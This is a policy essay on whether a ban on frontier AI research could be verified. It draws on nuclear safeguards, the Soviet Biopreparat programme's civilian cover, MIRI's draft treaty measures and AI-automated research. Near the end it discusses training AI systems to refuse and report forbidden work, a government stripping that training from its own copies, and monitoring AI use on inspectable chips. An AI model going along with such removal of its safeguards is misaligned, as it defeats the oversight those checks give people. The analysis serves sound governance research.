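In a search of four million records, software that wrongly flagged only one record in 10,000 would produce 400 false leads. Investigators could check 400 companies, but a government that accused them all would soon lose credibility. States can learn which patterns the software looks for and route purchases through companies with an ordinary trading history, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative seems too optimistic in suggesting that it may one day be impossible for anyone seeking nuclear weapons to evade detection.

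The method also needed a list of goods to look for. Nuclear analysts have decades of experience with specialised valves, metals and machine tools. For small-scale AI research, the list would contain little except chips.

### Material that inspectors can measure

Even the improved nuclear system depends on the fact that a country cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium. Baker notes that obtaining them is the hardest step. Both are relatively rare and radioactive, so inspectors can track them unusually well.

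They can also check the arithmetic of a plant. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) gives the example of a plant that takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% and 996 kilograms of waste with 0.35%:

(4 × 0.90) + (996 × 0.0035) ≈ 7.1 kilograms

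If the plant's records show less uranium-235 coming out than went in, inspectors know that either the measurements are wrong or some of it is missing. Scientists can also estimate how much plutonium a graphite reactor made in its lifetime, even after it has shut down, by measuring how much neutrons have changed the impurities in its graphite.

But nuclear material can also be hard to detect, so the contrast with AI is easy to exaggerate. National Research Council experts warn that stored bomb material is easy to shield and, even unshielded, can be detected only within about 100 metres. A building the size of a house could hold enough for hundreds of weapons. The experts consider an informant the surest way to find such a store, and Scher expects inspectors to find a covert AI project the same way. Estimates of past production are also imprecise. American reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tonnes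 of plutonium, so a 2% error would be about 1.5 tonnes. That is enough for nearly 190 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first bomb.

Algorithmic research has no equivalent of nuclear material for inspectors to measure. Researchers can copy a new training method without using up the original, so inspectors cannot track it by comparing what went in with what came out. The method also emits no radiation and leaves no residue on surfaces for inspectors to swab. Code, notes and computer logs may survive, but their owner can delete or encrypt them.

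Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, using them to verify compliance with rules on AI training would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. He also reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though they have faced few known attempts to cheat, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record. His argument covers training runs on thousands of specialised chips, but not research that needs only eight, which Barnett found was enough for many past innovations.

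The Additional Protocol does not require states to declare theoretical or basic scientific research. This exemption is workable for nuclear inspections because building a bomb also takes bomb material, and inspectors have some chance of finding the equipment needed to make it. A ban on algorithmic research could not include the same exemption, because the banned work may itself consist of theory and small experiments.

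## The Soviet biological weapons programme behind civilian institutes

Biological weapons give inspectors much less to measure than nuclear ones. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a tiny sample, in the same kind of tank that drug companies use to make antibiotics. From the 1970s the Soviet Union used this overlap to hide much of the largest known biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat, the fullest known case of civilian cover, ran for about fifteen years before a senior insider described it to a foreign government.

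### A treaty that left research legal

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft also prohibited research and provided for inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed both provisions. Governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but research on dangerous microbes stayed legal, so evidence that a Soviet laboratory was studying anthrax did not by itself establish a violation.

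Soviet leaders had decided to expand their programme before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the secret edict ordering the creation of Biopreparat was issued in 1971. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that the organisation took shape in 1973 and 1974.

The programme's main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because until 1964 the state had enforced the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov argued that genetic engineering, then a new way of moving genes between organisms, could produce better weapons. Several former programme scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that he had little interest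 in weapons and promoted them mainly to get money and influence. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The innocent explanation for the new institutes was therefore partly true, because the country was also trying to catch up with the West in biology.

### How the cover worked

Biopreparat recruited from the best universities, and most newcomers accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a bacterium causes disease. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred of the programme's scientists, describes four levels of secrecy in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*. At the second level, managers said the work was a defence against an aggressive American programme. Scientists learned that it was for attack only at the third level, and few ever knew everything their own institute did. Many staff could therefore have given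 a foreign colleague an honest account of their jobs that sounded harmless.

Many Biopreparat sites made medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad, which gave their tanks, dryers and deliveries a civilian explanation. At least seven or eight plants in the wider programme were also designed to switch to weapons production before a major war. Leitenberg estimates that they could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A country with such plants does not need a large stockpile, so inspectors have less to find in peacetime.

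The money came from the Ministry of Defence. Davis, who had worked on biological weapons for British defence intelligence, puts Biopreparat's cost at at least 1.5 billion roubles over its first fifteen years, or about 100 million a year. The average Soviet wage was roughly 2,000 roubles a year, so 100 million would only just have paid the 50,000 people he thinks the system employed at its height. Unless the staff was much smaller in most years, the true cost was probably well above his minimum.

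Estimates of the programme's size still differ widely.

| Source | Staff | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Davis | At least 50,000 in Biopreparat's system, plus about 15,000 in military facilities | 52 under Biopreparat |
| Smithson | About 65,000 in all, including 30,000 in Biopreparat | 40–50 in all |
| Federation of American Scientists | 25,000–32,000, plus about 10,000 in military laboratories | 20–30 |

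Some of the difference depends on who is counted. Biopreparat's sites included workshops and garages, and a technician might make animal vaccines one month and weapons material the next. Davis thinks civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any site, whereas the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, describes a staff split about evenly between new weapons and cures. Developing a cure for a disease that one's own side plans to spread could count as civilian work or weapons work.

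### What outsiders could see

Few Western analysts were looking for the programme. Davis recalls that after 1972 governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets, and the specialists retired or moved to other work. Many officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

American agencies nevertheless knew much of the programme's outline by 1985. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), a joint assessment that remains heavily censored, judged that secret facilities across the Soviet Union were using genetic engineering to develop new agents. It added that civilian plants could probably switch to producing them within days or weeks.

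Part of the evidence came from scientific papers. Researchers in Moscow had published work on a spectinomycin-resistant strain of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a disease several countries had studied as a weapon. Resistance to an antibiotic could make a weapon more effective because the disease would be harder to treat. But microbiologists also routinely create resistant strains for research, and a military programme would normally keep such work secret. The agencies also estimated that limited tests of new agents might have begun as early as 1981. They based this on the general level of published Soviet biotechnology and how long the programme had run.

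The same assessment described a large and legitimate civilian effort. More than 75 Soviet institutes and universities were doing genetic engineering or related research, and their goals included medicines, food and synthetic fuels. This effort would have produced many of the same papers, equipment orders and new laboratories whether or not part of it was for weapons. The agencies admitted that their data did not firmly connect known weapons tests with the new agents.

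The assessment also treated "yellow rain", a supposed toxin attack by Soviet allies in South-East Asia, as an established fact, but later investigations failed to support it. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said that American estimates of the Soviet programme "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence. The assessment was broadly right about the civilian institutes, but officials had good reason to distrust the people who wrote it.

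Satellite and aircraft photographs did not conclusively identify Soviet biological weapons sites. The Soviet military had tested biological weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea since the 1930s, and images from 1957 showed towers and security consistent with that use. A 1965 American report still did not call it a biological test site, partly because the test grids looked small and the island had no sophisticated airstrip. At Stepnogorsk, a huge anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, the storage bunkers were recognisable from above, but the other buildings looked much like those of any factory.

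Scientists' careers and travel also did little to reveal the programme. Only a few of the most trusted weapons scientists could go abroad, but the secret police watched every Soviet scientist who travelled or had foreign contacts, so a biologist's absence from a conference in Paris was normal. A recruit's move from Moscow State University to a vaccine institute looked like an ordinary career choice.

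### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped into the air. At least 68 people died. Rumours first reached foreigners in October of that year, through a Russian-language newspaper in West Germany.

Wampler and Blanton (2001) published the declassified American file in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. The file shows that analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from spring 1979 and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. In October 1979 the CIA considered a weapons accident only one possible explanation, but by 1980 American agencies thought it the most likely one.

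Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. An American professor living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he was sceptical. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the facts supported the Soviet account.

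After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson was able to check his earlier conclusion by taking a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and returning in 1993. Autopsy samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and mapping showed that nearly all known victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. He published his revised conclusion in 1994. The intelligence analysts had been right about the source, but part of their reasoning was wrong. They believed inhaled anthrax kills soon after exposure, so they blamed infected meat for deaths that came weeks later. Experiments from the 1950s had already shown that symptoms can take weeks to appear.

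Experts still disagree about how much escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, Smithson about 100 grams, and a 1986 booklet from the US Defense Intelligence Agency 10 kilograms. The amount matters because the convention allows defensive research, which could have released a gram, while kilograms would suggest a weapons factory. Proof that the spores came from a military laboratory therefore did not by itself prove a violation.

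The Sverdlovsk anthrax accident revealed nothing about civilian cover, because Compound 19 was openly an army facility. Afterwards the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, which was part of Biopreparat.

### Two defectors

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He told the British that the network's purpose was to make weapons and that its scientists were engineering new ones, facts that no photograph or paper had established.

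The programme continued despite his evidence. Britain and the United States protested in May 1990, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions by July 1991 when their leaders and officials pressed Moscow. Soviet documents described in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that officials debated how much to admit and decided to continue the denials. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American counterpart with talking points that stated, "We have no biological weapons."

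Ken Alibek (then Kanatjan Alibekov), a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected to the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had already admitted that the programme existed. Alibek had been one of the few people with access to information about all of it, and he described its research, factories and war plans in detail.

Some of Alibek's claims remain in dispute. He wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax, but the CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he had exaggerated yearly production. Western visitors to Stepnogorsk later found ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each, enough to make about 300 tons of anthrax in ten months, but this capacity does not show how much the factory made. Alibek also described plans to put plague and smallpox on long-range SS-18 missiles, and Davis writes that plague warheads were ready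 before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence that such a warhead existed.

Mikhail Gorbachev's role is uncertain too. Alibek says Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for new biological weapons in 1987. Hoffman considers his role unclear until May 1990, when a Politburo colleague sent him a selective account of the programme. After that, Gorbachev certainly knew of the programme but still denied it to Western leaders.

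Zilinskas explains that these questions are hard to resolve because the programme's official records are still secret and even senior Biopreparat managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions made at the highest level. Defectors are therefore likely to be most reliable about laboratories they ran or visited, and less reliable about missiles and Politburo meetings they mostly heard about from others.

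### What visitors could and could not settle

The first British and American team entered Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and others followed in 1993 and 1994. The teams visited seven facilities in all. Soviet staff had removed incriminating equipment and memorised cover stories.

The visitors still found chambers for testing how explosions spread germs through the air, unusual milling equipment, and safety barriers much stronger than the stated work required. The first team left more suspicious than when it arrived. The explosion chambers were stronger evidence than fermenters would have been, because all vaccine factories have fermenters but have little use for explosion chambers.

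The visits did not include the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories. Russia agreed to open them in September 1992, then obstructed the talks until they ended in 1996, and Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed. Outsiders do not know whether weapons work continued there. They gained access to the former civilian sites mostly through American and European programmes that paid to convert them to peaceful work. Leitenberg thinks this contact gave real assurance that those institutes had changed, which the brief inspections of 1991 could not have done.

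### The Soviet false alarm

The Soviet Union suspected the United States of using the same kind of cover. Secret police officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the American programme was continuing, and one Soviet theory was that it had moved into universities and private companies. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Their leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial.

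Soviet intelligence never found a hidden American programme, because there was none. But until 1971 the FBI and the US Army had encouraged the suspicion by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret weapons work. Leitenberg doubts that this changed Soviet policy. Like the analysts who dismissed Iraq's explanation for its aluminium tubes, the Soviets held a theory that was very hard to disprove. If they found no weapons work in one laboratory, they could conclude that it was in another of the country's thousands of laboratories.

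### The convention's yearly declarations

The convention has no inspectors of its own. Its members instead exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, which they agreed on in 1986 and expanded in 1991. Each state is supposed to report its highest-security laboratories, biological defence programme, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine factories, relevant laws and any past weapons work. For each main defence laboratory, it is also supposed to list the staff numbers, funding, publication policy and papers published that year. Members also promised to encourage open publication and scientific contacts, though in 2011 they dropped the separate form on contacts.

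A similar form could be useful under an AI research ban. If a laboratory declares 300 researchers and a policy of open publication, then releases only two papers, inspectors can ask about the discrepancy. Colleagues abroad could also report people who work there but are missing from the declared staff count.

The biological declarations have two serious weaknesses. The first is low participation. For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members took part in a given year, and by the early 2020s about half did. If half of all honest states send nothing, a missing declaration has a likelihood ratio of at most 2 in favour of cheating, even if every cheating state sends nothing. The second weakness is that cheating states do send declarations. The Soviet Union took part from the first exchange in 1987, while Biopreparat was operating. In its 1992 declaration, Russia admitted the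 past programme but claimed it had never achieved anything of military importance, which is hard to believe given that the Soviet Union had built Stepnogorsk.

Nobody has the power to check what states declare. Negotiations on a system of inspections began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to reconsider verification, among other subjects.

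### Civilian cover for AI research

A secret team would be easier to hide in civilian AI than Biopreparat was in Soviet medicine. If Davis is right, about 85% of the activity at Biopreparat's sites was for weapons, yet the cover worked for years. A covert team of 200 in an AI company with 10,000 employees would be only 2% of the staff. Its members would have the same degrees as their colleagues and use the same chips and software. They would not need equipment as distinctive as an explosion chamber, and a failed experiment would not make people nearby ill.

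Researchers' contacts with outsiders make a programme easier to detect. AI researchers change employers, keep in touch with former colleagues and often have friends abroad, whereas Biopreparat's scientists worked under constant surveillance and many lived in closed cities. Soviet biologists with doubts had no free press or independent court to turn to, and most could not leave the country.

The Soviet programme had a staff of 65,000 over fifteen years, or about a million person-years of work, and by late 1989 it had produced one senior defector. At that rate, a team of 200 AI researchers working for five years, or 1,000 person-years, would have about a one in a thousand chance of producing a defector. By this rough estimate, each AI researcher would have to be several hundred times as likely to defect as a Soviet employee for a defection to be as likely as not.

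One defector is too few to estimate reliably how often insiders expose secret programmes, and the Soviet comparison understates the chance that they would expose an AI programme. Most Soviet staff knew too little to expose the programme they worked on, while a researcher who tests a new training method will usually understand what it is for. Many AI researchers can also resign and speak to a journalist, and the proposed rewards and protections for whistleblowers would make that easier.

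But a state could reduce this advantage. China already requires some AI specialists to get permission before they travel, and a covert project would probably impose stricter rules on fewer people. Its managers could also copy Biopreparat's second level of secrecy by telling researchers that a rival country was cheating and that their own work was only a precaution. Researchers who believed this would have less reason to report the project.

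## A draft treaty's plan for watching researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has a detailed plan for persuading AI researchers to report secret projects, and for finding the projects if they don't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with the treaty's ban on research.

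MIRI advocates halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, because its staff think developers are not on track to make such systems safe. They think the halt might have to last decades, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet want one.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. It would also move every cluster with the computing power of more than 16 H100 chips into a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, unmonitored. Barnett found that eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations he studied, so much algorithmic research could continue on these smaller clusters.

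Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on the research itself. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, 16 chips could do what about 1,300 do now.

The ban would cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which work in these areas could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal unless it also made AI more capable in general.

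### Interviews, employment records and resident auditors

Each state would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The agency would also give people a secure place to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Because states would not trust one another's agencies, the draft suggests three international checks on people.

The first is interviews, in which American and Chinese officials would question people who used to do the prohibited research or who now work close to it. The researcher's own government could supervise, to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. Supervision would protect the researcher but could defeat the purpose, since few people would talk about their government's secret project with one of its officials in the room. Interviews might still expose a cover story if colleagues described the same job differently.

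Inspectors would also monitor where these people work. The treaty text in the November paper mentions only "employment status", but another version of the same article, *Article IX* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, adds "whereabouts". An employment record might show that an engineer works for a cloud-computing company, while her movements might show that she spends every weekday at a military site. Tracking her movements would reveal more about a covert project, but it would also reveal much more about her private life.

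Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar programme would give AI researchers less reason to join a covert project and make them easier for inspectors to find.

As a third check, the United States and China would place resident auditors in selected organisations, such as former frontier laboratories. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An auditor who knew a company well might notice a team whose work nobody would explain, so this check is the most promising of the three against civilian cover. But auditors would also see trade secrets, which neither country would want to show the other, and a state could move its secret team to a building without an auditor.

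### Eight ways to look for a covert project

Scher's paper lists 28 measures. Twelve apply to declared organisations, five to monitored chips, three to stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods, and eight to covert projects. The table keeps his order of priority, which reflects an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks.

| Measure | What it would involve | Precedent or weakness |
|---|---|---|
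| Whistleblowers | Secure channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families | The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Intelligence on known targets | Intercepting messages, tracing payments for chips or staff, and talking to people close to suspects | Long-established practice |
| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Identifying people and organisations likely to cheat | Research needs few chips, so there is little to see |
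| Interviews | Questioning researchers and officials | Inspectors of chemical plants already have this right |
| Searches | Examining buildings, files and computers, perhaps with an international judge's approval | No state has yet used its right to demand a surprise chemical weapons inspection |
| Orders from leaders | Declaring secret AI work a serious offence, even for people obeying orders | In 1973 the CIA's director ordered staff to report activities outside the agency's charter |
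| Lie detection | Polygraph tests, and research into better ones | Scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening |
| Sting operations | Posing as a secret project to catch willing researchers or chip sellers | Police use them against drug dealers and terrorists |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects, partly because both are well established. An informant or an intercepted message can also reveal where to search or whom to interview. If a project has a small team and few chips, a person who knows about it may be the only lead.

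The draft is surprisingly weak on how inspectors would follow up such a lead. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so as written, either could apparently veto an inspection of its own laboratory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it.

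### How an insider could report

The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues hope that some people inside a covert project would report it because they feared superintelligence.

One clause could put informants at risk by requiring the technical body to give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, the clause would send a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project to Beijing. The draft separately protects informants' identities, but in a small team the details of a report might show who wrote it. The engineer would be safer going straight to a foreign government, which the draft also allows.

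*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, suggests a more careful procedure. Companies would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building controlled by foreign inspectors. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had talked. Inspectors would show employees the company's declarations about their own work and ask whether they were true. An employee who had never heard of a secret project could still help, for instance by noticing that a declared project had far fewer staff than the company claimed.

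This procedure works only if the right people make the visits. A state would not put the members of a covert project on the list, though colleagues who knew them might mention the omission. Baker and colleagues designed their system for AI work that uses thousands of chips for months, which typically involves hundreds of people. By their count, OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues consider the reliability of whistleblower programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

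The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. Suppose each member of a covert project has a 1 in 1,400 chance each year of reporting it, and that members decide independently. A team of 200 working for five years puts in 1,000 person-years, so the chance of at least one report is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,400)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 51%

For a team of 20 over the same period, the chance is only 7%. The assumed rate is invented and is about 700 times the rate at which senior insiders defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme. But AI researchers might well be far more willing to report than Soviet staff were, especially if they were offered a reward and a safe place to go.

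Rewards could also attract false reports, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for claims that investigators had confirmed. MIRI's 2025 draft leaves out payment because governments might see it as bribing citizens to betray their country, but Scher's later paper favours paying. Honest informants can also be wrong. The claim that Iraq had recalled its nuclear scientists came from two people without direct, current knowledge. A single report would therefore be much better grounds for an inspection than for an accusation.

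### Who would show up in public sources

Scher thinks public sources would mainly catch people who are not hiding, such as independent researchers who publish forbidden work out of conviction. Baker and colleagues similarly treat public information as a supplement to stronger checks.

Public sources could still help inspectors decide whom to interview. Papers and professional profiles show who has worked on frontier models, so inspectors could compare these sources with a state's declared list of researchers. A well-known specialist missing from the list would be worth asking about.

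### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Scher's working figure is tens of thousands of researchers, but the number ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who counts as relevant to frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues estimated the lower end by adding up the people credited on six companies' models, from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. They raised the total of 2,708 to about 5,000 to allow for companies that publish no usable lists, such as Anthropic and xAI. The estimate is rough because author lists can include people who aren't researchers, such as the business and compliance staff listed on DeepSeek's papers. The upper end includes everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI.

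David Luan, who headed Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, gave a much smaller number in a 2025 interview that Scher and colleagues cite. He said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget for building a frontier model. If a covert project needed several of them, inspectors could watch the whole group closely with few resources. But many people Luan would not trust with that budget could still contribute useful ideas. DeepSeek hired mostly students and recent graduates, few of whom would have been on such a list.

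Suppose inspectors watch 30,000 people and that each year 1% of them make a career change that the inspectors cannot explain from records:

30,000 × 0.01 = 300 leads a year

The rate is invented, but it shows how much the workload depends on whom inspectors decide to watch.

| Group | Approximate size | Leads a year at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a frontier model | Under 150 | 1 or 2 |
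| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| The group in this example | 30,000 | 300 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | 10 million | 100,000 |

If no state is cheating, all 300 leads are false. They might be people who are ill, caring for a parent, or working for an unannounced start-up. If a state recruits 50 people from the list and doesn't disguise their moves, there are about 350 leads, and one in seven is real. If it gives 40 of the 50 a convincing cover job, only 10 of 310 leads are real, or about 3%.

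A team of 12 inspectors could follow up 300 leads in a year if each lead took one inspector two weeks. The inspectors should also compare leads with one another, because ten former colleagues who all moved to the same city would be much more suspicious than ten unconnected people. They would have to treat each lead only as a reason to ask questions, since nearly all of the people concerned would have done nothing wrong.

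Inspectors would probably have far more leads just after a ban, when thousands of specialists lost their jobs at once. In the earlier example of a state that complied with a ban, 15% of its frontier researchers left no public trace within two years. At that rate, 4,500 out of 30,000 people would leave none. Employers, tax offices and pension funds could account for most of them, but many of those records would come from the government that inspectors suspected. A state able to run a covert project could also invent an employer and pay the taxes.

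### Repression, privacy and harm to lawful research

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A treaty that required states to record researchers' jobs and movements would give an authoritarian government a pretext for tracking its critics. Whistleblower programmes carry less of this risk because they don't require anyone to keep a list of suspects. Scher considers them minimally invasive, while other measures would need extremely careful design.

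Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is more likely to end in tyranny. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, one to ten people might hold unrivalled power. They add that governments already have extensive surveillance powers, and suggest limiting new ones through narrow scope, multilateral control and transparency.

The first reply will persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is realistic and that a treaty could prevent it. Even for them, it supports a treaty in general but doesn't show that any particular kind of surveillance would do more good than harm. The proposed safeguards would also be weakest in countries without independent courts, where people need them most, because a researcher there could do little if officials ignored the safeguards.

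To protect privacy, Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to a narrow set of questions that both sides had agreed on. Scher suggests that governments sponsor research into lie detection, since even an unreliable result might prompt a useful investigation. Baker and colleagues accept that a reliable lie detector would make interviews more effective, but they decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

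The ban could also harm research it does not forbid. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the effects outside AI would be negligible, but concede that the restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a team trying to improve the reading of medical scans might discover a training method that improves every kind of model. Scher suggests that researchers in sensitive areas could submit their plans for approval, but points out that nobody can reliably predict what a study will lead to. Many people would probably avoid work near the boundary, especially if violations could mean prison.

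American law may also be an obstacle. Since 1946 it has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. A similar rule for AI methods would affect many more people, and courts might reject it.

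### When AI does the research

The plan to watch researchers assumes that a covert project needs many of them. AI companies are already handing part of their research to AI systems, which have no careers to trace and cannot seek asylum. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines automation of AI research as any use of AI that speeds up work on improving AI systems. The definition includes everything from a programmer's coding assistant to a laboratory that runs without people, so a company can truthfully report extensive automation and still depend on its researchers.

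In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to build an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, had already told The Information that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks.

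OpenAI reported that its AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this measures how much work the company gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents do limited parts of it.

Anthropic's figures mostly concern code. In June 2026 The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder put the share at more than 90%. Writing code is only one part of research, so neither figure measures the share of research that AI performs. Both outlets reported that the company's bottleneck had become the time people need to review what Claude writes.

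Tests that outsiders can also use provide some evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of a set of published studies in 2024, and nearly all 15 months later. But the systems had the original code and data, and repeating a study is easier than designing one. Anthropic notes that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

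Outsiders who want to know how much AI research has been automated depend on figures that the companies choose to publish and that nobody independent has verified. A company may want to impress investors with rapid automation or draw attention to the risks of automation. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop, found that the evidence came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures. Experts at the workshop disagreed about whether automation would accelerate or level off, and doubted that new data would settle the question.

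Even partial automation would make a covert project harder to find. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, which The Decoder summarises, people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. At that ratio, two people could do the work of the 200-person team in the earlier example, and inspectors would have to find those two among the 30,000 people whose careers they were watching. If each of the two still had a 1 in 1,400 chance each year of reporting the project, the chance of a report within five years would fall from 51% to less than 1%.

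Such a small team is an extreme case. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still lead organisations, supervise AI systems, and build and maintain data centres. A secret project might therefore have electricians and security guards who could report it, though they would know less about the research. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A government could undo that training in its own copies of the systems, but the people who did so could become whistleblowers too.

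Automating AI research makes some monitoring more acceptable, because reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer objections than reading a person's messages. Software on chips that inspectors can reach could check whether anyone was using AI for prohibited research. But a covert project would run its AI systems on hidden chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI can do most of the research without human experts.

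## Whether rival states could see a secret superintelligence project

Governments would want to find a rival's secret data centres even without a treaty. A state that feared a rival was about to build superintelligence might try to disable the project, but it would first have to know that the project existed and roughly how far it had got. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal for deterrence by sabotage, depends on states being able to find this out. The 2026 scenario AI 2040: Plan A relies instead on an agreement between the United States and China, and its authors have tried to estimate how much computing power a cheating government could hide.

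### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares its proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), with mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other for fear of retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

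Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would preemptively disable the project, by anything from a cyberattack to a strike on data centres. Every government would know that the others might do this, so in theory none would make the bid. The argument depends on the assumptions that superintelligence could quickly produce weapons that overcame other countries' nuclear deterrents, and that no rival would trust a promise not to use them.

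The proposal includes several measures to keep the stand-off stable. Governments would agree on an escalation ladder, a graded series of responses in which a small act of sabotage serves as a warning. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would develop ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots for the public.

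### Signs that could mislead a rival

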